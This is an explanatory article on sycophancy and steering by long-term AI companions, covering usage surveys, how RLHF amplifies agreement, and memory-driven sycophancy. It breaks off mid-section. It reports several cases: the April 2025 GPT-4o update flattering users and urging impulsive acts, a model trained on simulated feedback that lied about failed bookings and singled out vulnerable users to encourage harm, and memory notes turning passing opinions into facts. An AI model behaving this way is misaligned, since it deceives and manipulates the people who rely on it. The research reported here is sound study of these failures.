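# Sycophancy and steering in long-term AI companions

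## What AI companions are, and what counts as steering

An AI companion is a conversational AI that one person returns to over weeks or months for company, advice or support. Some companies sell such systems as friends or romantic partners whose name and personality the customer can choose. Far more people regularly bring their worries to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Both kinds run on large language models, which are programs that learn how to continue a conversation by training on large amounts of text. A companion can influence its user badly by agreeing too readily, or by moving the user towards choices that are not really their own.

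People confided in machines long before language models existed. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that in 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. Users told it their troubles, which alarmed him. Microsoft launched the chatbot Xiaoice in China in 2014, Replika followed in 2017, and Character.AI, where users write the characters, opened to the public in 2022.

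Definitions of AI companions vary in breadth. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. New York's law is narrower. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a companion must simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it doesn't mention memory or unprompted questions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out. Defining companions by what they do is the most useful approach for studying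 influence, because advice about a marriage has the same effect whether the app store lists the product under friendship or productivity. New York's criterion of unprompted questions is still important because it captures initiative, meaning that the assistant speaks or acts when nobody has asked it to, as with a reminder, a warning or an interruption.

### How many people use them

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. Personal uses were much rarer, with 10% having turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults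 under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which reports an Elon University survey, classed 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users". This is far higher than Pew's figures because it includes anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was entertainment, which 66% of the group selected. Only 38% had asked for personal advice, and 20% had used AI when lonely. Those are roughly 10% and 5% of all internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's numbers, so the 27% should not be read as the share of Americans with an AI friend. Asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% of the group called it just a tool, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant.

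Estimates for teenagers vary in the same way. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 12% of US teens turn to chatbots for personal support, while Knox and colleagues cite one that 52% interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

Among adults, most of this use is on general assistants. In the Elon group, 54% used ChatGPT most and 1% used Character.AI most. The dedicated apps still have many users. Rijo puts Character.AI at over 20 million monthly users in spring 2026, and the whole category at about 220 million downloads by July 2025. Downloads overstate use, since one person can install several apps and stop using them.

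Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an automated analysis of a million conversations with the company's assistant. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of those questions concerned work and careers.

In an invented but ordinary case, a claims handler at an insurance company has begun to dread work. One evening in January she tells her AI companion and asks whether she should leave. She asks again after a poor appraisal, after a quarrel with her husband about the mortgage, and occasionally after a good week. By June she has had perhaps eighty of these conversations and has still not decided. All the companion's information about the job came from her, mostly on evenings when she was unhappy enough to write.

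### Two forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. One of Anthropic's examples, telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", closely fits the claims handler. If her manager really is bullying her, a companion that says so is being accurate, not sycophantic. Kindness about a hard week isn't sycophantic either.

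Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy protects the user's good opinion of themselves through excessive agreement or flattery. For example, the claims handler describes snapping at a colleague, and the companion assures her that anyone would have done the same. In perspective sycophancy, which can occur in the same answer, the assistant adopts too much of the user's viewpoint when it frames information, perhaps without endorsing or complimenting anything. For example, she asks how appraisals work in large firms, and the companion presents them as a device for holding wages down because that is how she has been talking since January.

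Researchers need different measures for the two forms. For agreement, Jain and colleagues had a language model judge whether replies to personal dilemmas suggested any wrongdoing by the person asking. For perspective, they asked participants to rate how closely political explanations reflected their own views. The second form is harder to define, and Jain and colleagues concede that how much mirroring is too much is a normative question. Some adaptation is good service. Personalisation means adapting to what the system knows about a particular user, such as by beginning an answer with the claims handler's mortgage, and she would be right to want that.

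Studies also differ in what they count as sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues list agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting existing political views, and failing to question how a user has framed a situation. Because the term covers all of these, rates from different studies cannot be compared directly.

Users notice some sycophancy. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report on the Elon survey, reports that 35% of the group said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. One respondent wrote, "It is dangerous since it validates almost every feeling or idea." The 35% figure is a poor measure of how common sycophancy is because it covers only what people detect, and people tend to find an explanation sensible when it is tilted towards their own view. Sycophancy comes partly from training assistants on people's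 approval, which can reward agreement.

### Steering and its neighbours

Steering is moving a person's beliefs, values or choices towards an outcome they did not choose and might not accept if they saw how it was done. Much influence is not steering, including some that changes a person's mind completely.

Suppose the companion tells the claims handler that her contract requires three months' notice and that her savings would last five. That is informing, and it may be enough to settle her decision. If she asks what it would do in her place, and it recommends finding another job before resigning and explains why, that is advice. If it argues hard for staying, that is open persuasion, even if she finds it tiresome, as long as she can see that it is arguing and the arguments are honest ones she can examine.

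A nudge is a prompt or change of presentation that makes one option more likely to be chosen while leaving the others open. The idea comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who, according to Nallur (2024), allow nudges only to make a beneficial decision more likely or a harmful one harder, as when a pension plan is the default or a canteen moves sugary food to a higher counter. A Sunday-evening reminder to update her CV would be a nudge. Nudges work equally well when the choice benefits someone other than the person being nudged, so an influence can still be steering even if it leaves every option open.

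Suppose that whenever she wavers, the companion brings up the appraisal and the bad Mondays but never the good weeks. Over some months, leaving comes to seem obvious, and the conclusion seems like her own. She might well object if she saw a list of what the companion had left out. This is steering, even though each statement is true and a fact-checker who reviewed the answers one at a time would find no errors.

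People can miss this sort of influence. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) showed in a behavioural experiment that conversational models can significantly shift what consumers prefer without their being aware of it. Choosing a product is very different from resigning, so the result is little evidence of how far a companion could move someone on a decision they have agonised over.

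The definition doesn't require intent. A company might profit from the claims handler's decision, or training might have given the model an unplanned habit of returning to whatever got the longest replies. The definition's weak spot is the phrase "might not accept", which refers to a reaction that usually never happens. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own or act against their own values. Another substitute is to ask the claims handler a year later whether she approves, but this fails if the conversations have also changed what she approves of.

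### Why agreeing and steering can go together

A companion can steer a person even while agreeing with everything they say, because people have more than one wish and deferring to one can mean favoring it over another. Sycophancy and steering are therefore not opposite ends of a scale, so adding more of one does not necessarily correct the other, and a well-designed companion is not simply a midpoint between giving way on everything and taking over.

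Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a smoker who wants a cigarette now and also wants to stop smoking. Handing over the cigarette serves the first wish at the expense of the second. Similarly, the claims handler wants to hear that she should leave her job when she writes at eleven at night after a bad day, but on a Saturday morning she wants to decide carefully, with the mortgage in view. Sycophancy defers to the momentary wish, while steering replaces her judgement with some other outcome. If she writes mostly on bad nights and the companion agrees with her each time, the agreement adds up to steady pressure in one direction, and she may resign without much of the careful thought she wanted to give the decision.

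There is some truth in the objection that this is still her own choice, since every push started with something she said. People are entitled to act on strong feelings, and a companion that overrode her late-night wishes in the name of her "real" ones would be steering too, perhaps more arrogantly. The test is whether she would accept the process if she saw all of it. If she asked for a place to let off steam and got one, the companion did no harm, but it misled her if she thought she was getting a second opinion.

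A companion can also use flattery to steer a user towards something they never raised. "You are far too talented for that place" is pleasant to hear, but it also implies that the user should go elsewhere. Sycophancy and steering can also occur separately. Excessive praise for a cover letter may not change any decision, and a companion that constantly contradicts its user can still steer them by wearing them down.

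### What changes when one source speaks for months

Most advice from strangers does little lasting harm because people hear it only once. People talk to a companion repeatedly, so a slight bias that hardly matters in one conversation matters over eighty if it always runs the same way. Friends and relatives have biases too, but theirs differ and partly cancel out. A single model's biases are more likely to persist between conversations.

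The companion also learns intimate details about the user. In the Elon survey, 39% of the group had told AI things they would not tell other people, and many assistants can store such details in a memory profile, a summary of facts about the user. The details that help an assistant fit its advice to a person also show which appeals will work on them. Users who trust the assistant may then check its advice less, and 46% of the group had complete trust or a lot of trust in the information and advice they got from AI. Someone who has had months of sound help with spreadsheets and recipes may not check the assistant's advice about quitting their job.

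AI companions may also change how much people listen to one another. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends, family and partners can offer pushback that limits the damage from a sycophantic assistant, and they argue that the larger long-term risk is a gradual change in those relationships. Knox and colleagues likewise list a decline in human social influence, relative to influence from AI, among the possible harms. The figures are mixed. Rainie and Husser found that 53% of their group regularly used only one chatbot, and in Anthropic's sample only 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned any other source of support, though others may have had support they didn't mention. But 59% of Rainie and Husser's group would rather talk with friends and family than with AI, while 11% preferred AI, and only 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people.

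One-time surveys of self-reports cannot confirm these concerns. The concerns also apply in some degree to an old friend or a spouse, whose long acquaintance usually counts in favour of their advice. A companion with a record of the whole spring could help the claims handler by reminding her that she felt just as desperate in February and changed her mind after a week off. The length of these relationships is also uncertain. The Elon report puts 48% of them at one to two years, but Rainie and Husser's tables show that respondents were asked how long they had been interacting with AI at all.

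Dependence means reliance on the assistant that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces their own judgement or other relationships. Neither frequent use nor fondness establishes it. In the Elon group, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot if they no longer could, and 36% said they would not miss it at all; a fifth had used AI to assess whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent. The claims handler could consult her companion every day of a job search and stop using it once she starts the new job, without ever having been dependent on it. She would be dependent if she could no longer answer her manager's emails without checking the wording with it first, or if she had stopped discussing the job with her husband because the companion was easier to talk to.

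## How training on user approval rewards agreement

Companies turn a model that predicts text into an assistant in stages. They first train it to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people or by existing models. Then they have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores depend partly on people's approval, so if those people prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant can learn to agree.

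### From choices to scores

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose the claims handler's question, whether she should resign, turns up during training. The developer samples two answers from the model. Answer A tells her that she has put up with enough and should go. Answer B asks what she would live on until she found another job. A paid rater reads both and picks one. After many thousands of such choices, on prompts of every kind, the developer trains a second model to predict them. This preference model (also called a reward model) takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score, written r. The scores have to fit the raters' choices through a fixed rule:

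P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, raters choose each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, raters choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. The rule does not depend on why the rater chose. If one rater picks A because it is sound advice and another picks it because it is nice to hear, both choices raise r(A) in the same way.

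In the last step, the developer trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Because people no longer need to read each answer, this training can go on for a very long time. An assistant trained on the score alone can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for departing from the original model.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

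Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this last step does to agreement. The assistant's goal in training is the average score minus w times its distance from the original model, where w is the penalty weight and the distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ (the KL divergence). The best possible trade-off has an exact form. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/w), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With only two kinds of answer, this gives:

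new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/w)

Suppose raters pick the agreeable answer 55% of the time. The score gap that fits their choices is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Dividing this by a penalty weight of 0.1 gives an exponent of about 2, which multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by about 7.4. An assistant that gave the agreeable answer half the time before training now gives it about 88% of the time, although the raters were close to indifferent.

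The result depends heavily on the penalty weight. At a weight of 1, the agreeable share would settle at 55%, the same as among the raters, and at 0.5 it would reach 60%. The result also depends on how often the assistant gave the agreeable answer before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, it would end up at 7%. Training on approval therefore has little effect on factual questions where the original model almost never gives the agreeable answer. It can have much more effect on a question like the claims handler's, which the model could easily answer either way.

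Real flattering answers differ from one another, as do real corrections, and Shapira and colleagues show that these differences can change whether training rewards agreement. Under strong optimisation, a few flattering answers with very high scores can make the assistant more likely to agree, even if flattering answers score lower on average. Conversely, raters may slightly favour agreement in most pairs but reject it so firmly in a few that the preference model ends up scoring correction higher.

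Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the top-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Optimisation strengthens whatever bias the scores already have, and on most of these questions the replies that corrected the user scored higher on average.

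### Early evidence from human choices

Sharma and colleagues gave the first detailed evidence that human choices reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset that records which answer people preferred, and had GPT-4 label them for 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal. The effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A six-point effect is still about as large as the one in the worked example.

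Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers endorsing them with answers correcting them. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for its high score.

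Optimizing against the same preference model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 sampled answers made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant increasingly slanted its feedback towards what the user liked and repeated users' mistakes. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier training on human text and model answers must have contributed too.

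### When users do the rating

Users of an AI companion judge answers to their own questions, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person will tend to share any mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this conjecture, but companies have trained models on users' reactions for years.

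Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, was early to train reward models on what users did next. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward model that kept the most users counted a reply as good if the person went on chatting and did not ask for a different reply. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, normally four, and the app showed the one with the highest score. After 30 days, retention was 30.3% higher than in a comparison group without the reward model. Across the company's experiments, the average conversation grew by up to 70%. Chai did not retrain the chatbot or check whether the winning replies were more agreeable. People also stay for a good story, so the result is evidence about engagement and only indirectly about sycophancy.

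Direct training on user ratings can produce much worse behaviour, at least in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds. The model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to steer users who were wondering whether to try something harmful, by leaving out the bad consequences.

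The researchers then made only some of the simulated users exploitable. In therapy-like conversations, these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests were no worse than before training. Attempts to fix the problem sometimes backfired. For example, filtering harmful conversations out of the booking data stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of booking.

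The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the rules by which those users rewarded harm, so the results do not indicate how many real people would reward such behaviour. They do show that a company can't rely on the good sense of its average user, because training can teach a model to treat a small group of users differently.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a later study at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They combined this score with scores for helpfulness and safety, varied its weight, and tested the resulting models on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each. The heavier weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%, while a lighter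 weight raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Users had given hearts to only about one message in a thousand, yet those reactions changed the chatbot's manner for everyone. It became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, since people often give a heart to a friendly farewell. Chai's signal favored replies that kept people talking, while Meta's produced a chatbot that tended to close the conversation. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or look for targeted manipulation, so their test neither confirms nor rules out the pattern that Williams and colleagues found. They did find that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

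### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update combined several changes, partly meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

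The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Someone like the claims handler, writing late after a bad day, could have received all of this in one reply. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because users had responded positively. The users' approval was weak evidence of safety, since much the same kind of approval had helped to cause the problem.

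The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs signal mattered compared with the other changes. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

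### Training for warmth

Agreement may also come from training a model to sound kind, even if nobody rates its answers. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

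The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals on average, which is lower than the 10 to 30 points stated in the abstract. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. People often express both to companions, so ordinary accuracy tests, which include neither, probably understate the problem for companions.

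To check whether retraining itself had damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in the smallest one, which suggests that they had mostly not lost the underlying ability. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect to training it to be warm, but smaller and less consistent.

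Training a model to be warm may make it less accurate because of the human writing it learns from. People who want to be kind often soften the truth, and a model that learns their tone may learn to do the same. The researchers suggest this explanation but have not tested it. They used a fairly simple training method and do not claim that every way of making a model warm would reduce accuracy as much. A company that rewarded warmth and accuracy together might avoid much of the loss.

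### Tracing agreement from preference data to personalisation

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, used a single measure to examine three possible sources of sycophancy: human preference data, the AI judges developers use in training, and personal information a model receives along with a question.

Their measure counts agreement as a failure only where the user's claim needed correcting or qualifying. A language model sorts each reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and considers whether the claim was valid. Its judgments matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies. For the second and third parts, the team wrote 3,298 test messages designed to invite undue agreement, each in the voice of one of 953 synthetic people.

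For the first part, the researchers graded answers from three public datasets of human choices. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, contains choices by crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, recruited to capture a range of values. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap is the first share minus the second, in percentage points.

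| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Overall gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement was weak and often appeared where agreement was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the idea that raters generally reward flattery. The Chatbot Arena votes are a worrying exception because they favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morals and relationships, the sort of claims people bring to a companion.

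A weak preference for agreement could still have a strong effect after optimisation. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the choices in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 55% in the worked example. Some of those answers will have won for other reasons, such as being clearer. The researchers did not train a model on the choices, so they could not observe the effect of optimising for them. They suggest that a model trained on many valid claims might learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

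The second part concerned AI judges, language models that developers often use in place of people to score answers against written criteria, called a rubric. The researchers picked 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

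For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models whose rubrics emphasised the values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of the test messages, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposites and 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral judge. Emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points. With 20 randomly chosen values, agreement increased for some and decreased for others, so the effect depends on how a rubric defines its value.

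The average gap of 2.95 points is far smaller than the rise from 50% to 88% in the worked example. The example gives the end point of optimisation for two answers that differ only in how agreeable they are. A real run stops earlier, and its judge's scores also depend on other qualities. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when training ended.

The third part produced the largest effect. The researchers gave 14 models the test messages with and without personal context, and looked at one reply each time. A one-paragraph profile of the person, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

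A long history of personal chat without a profile also raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the chat came from a different person. An equally long history of science, math and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. All the people were synthetic and the messages were designed to provoke agreement, so these figures show how sensitive the models are but don't measure how often real companions give in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, with no personal context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

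## How memory of one person changes the answers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the personal profiles for their test themselves. In a real companion, software writes the profile by selecting what to keep from the user's conversations. The language model stays the same from one conversation to the next. It answers the claims handler differently from other people because it receives her new message plus whatever the software has saved about her.

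### From a conversation to the next prompt

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system's work into extraction, retrieval and formatting. In extraction, a language model reads a conversation and writes short notes about the user. Mem0, a popular memory service, stores these notes as plain sentences, while Zep links facts in a graph and MemOS adds details such as dates. When a new message arrives, the retrieval step looks for related notes. Formatting then places those notes in the prompt, often as a bulleted list above the message.

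According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), system prompts extracted from commercial assistants suggest that these products usually add a fixed set of notes at the start of every conversation instead of searching for relevant ones.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the full process as three functions:

M = Extract(D)

R(q) = Retrieve(q, M)

y = G(q, R(q))

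Here D is the past conversations, M the stored notes, q the new message, R(q) the notes retrieved for it, and y the answer from the model G. D does not appear in the last line because the model receives the notes but not the conversations, so it cannot check the notes against what the user wrote.

Suppose the claims handler wrote in January, after a bad day, that she couldn't face another year in insurance. The companion sympathised, then reminded her how much she had enjoyed training a new colleague. The software might save this as "User wants to leave the insurance industry," with no record of the bad day or the companion's reply. In May she asks how to prepare for her appraisal. The software retrieves the note because it concerns her job, and the companion suggests using the meeting to negotiate an exit.

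### How a passing opinion becomes a fact

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models, using Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two personal-assistant programs that write their own notes. In each task, a simulated user made a questionable claim during a five-message chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation but kept the notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and described a method for keeping everything. The assistant saved this as the user's preference. When it was later asked for a guide to help a client declutter, it told the client to catalogue every item.

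In 38.8% of runs, the assistant recorded the claim as a lasting preference, a background fact or a procedure to reuse, giving it more authority than the user did. In 25.0%, the record no longer showed that the claim came from the user. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it, compared with 35.6% where it had not. Assistants may save claims they would have repeated anyway, which would exaggerate the gap, but it was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task.

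Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims as notes when users voiced them as opinions, and 74% when users presented the same claims as notes they had written themselves. OpenClaw saved 7% of the claims voiced as opinions. If each conversation had an independent 7% chance of turning an opinion into a note, the chance of at least one such note would be about 52% after ten conversations and over 99% after eighty. Real conversations are not independent, but a low rate per conversation offers little protection to someone who keeps returning to the same complaint.

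Newer models relied on the user's claim much less often overall. With Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 did so in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6-Sol in 15.2%. But saving the claim still raised the rate, from 16.8% to 40.8% across the newest models from four developers.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues collected real conversations by asking 38 students from 11 US colleges to send their everyday text questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on about ten different days, about topics such as coursework, fitness and stress. The chatbot kept each student's questions in one continuous conversation.

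The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, where readers had blamed the poster in every case. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the poster was at fault. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile distilled from that conversation. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

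| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had far more effect than the whole conversation it came from. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the personal details, but their design cannot separate the two effects.

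The length of the context also played a part. When the researchers filled it with synthetic chats about factual and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the student, agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, that is close to the effect of the student's own conversation. Llama's results are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish with many long conversations and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations for that model.

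Viewpoint mirroring depends on what a person has revealed, whereas some models agree more when given almost any long context. On average, adding a student's conversation made no significant difference to how closely the student thought political explanations by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own views. The models also guessed each student's politics, and students rated the guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude. When a guess was very accurate, students rated the match between the explanations and their views a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when the model could infer nothing.

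### Where the process goes wrong

Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer built a test called MIST to find out which step of the memory process causes sycophancy. For each of 398 science and medical questions and 200 everyday moral dilemmas, they simulated a short chat in which a user held a mistaken view and an assistant gently corrected it. Five models answered the question after seeing either the whole chat or only the notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had made from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken answer.

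When given the whole chat, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral dilemmas. When given only notes, it switched on 41.2% with Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole chat to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The figures for moral dilemmas probably overstate the harm. In one dilemma, a bully demands a boy's lunch money, and the boy can stand up to him or run out of the room. The test counts running as the wrong answer, but a model that recommends it because it remembers that the user dislikes confrontation might be giving sensible personal advice.

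Several comparisons point to extraction as the main problem. With Mem0's notes, the switching rate was almost the same whether the assistant had challenged the user's view (42.1%) or endorsed it (43.7%), so the notes apparently preserved little of the challenge. Zep keeps more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant pushed back. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. Replacing the notes with a conversation summary, however short, roughly halved switching on average, which suggests that what the memory keeps matters more than how much it keeps.

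Formatting also contributed. Presenting the raw chat as a list of "memories", without changing the words, raised switching on moral dilemmas from 12.6% to 21.4%. The label may lead a model to treat an argument as established information.

Xiang and colleagues attribute more of the errors to how models use their notes. They tested seven memory systems on tasks where a note should not decide the answer, or where a newer preference had replaced an older one. With the small model Qwen3-8B and three of the systems, 61–62% of all errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant note. Extraction may still have contributed to these errors, since a note can count as relevant even if it lost its context when it was extracted.

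Cases where the user had changed their mind were especially difficult. The memory system A-Mem gave Qwen3-8B both the old and the new preference in nearly every such case, but the model answered only 24% of them correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, got 73% of the whole task right with the same system. The claims handler's wish to leave comes and goes, so her companion would have contradictory notes from January and May and would have to work out which still applied.

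### Notes that intrude

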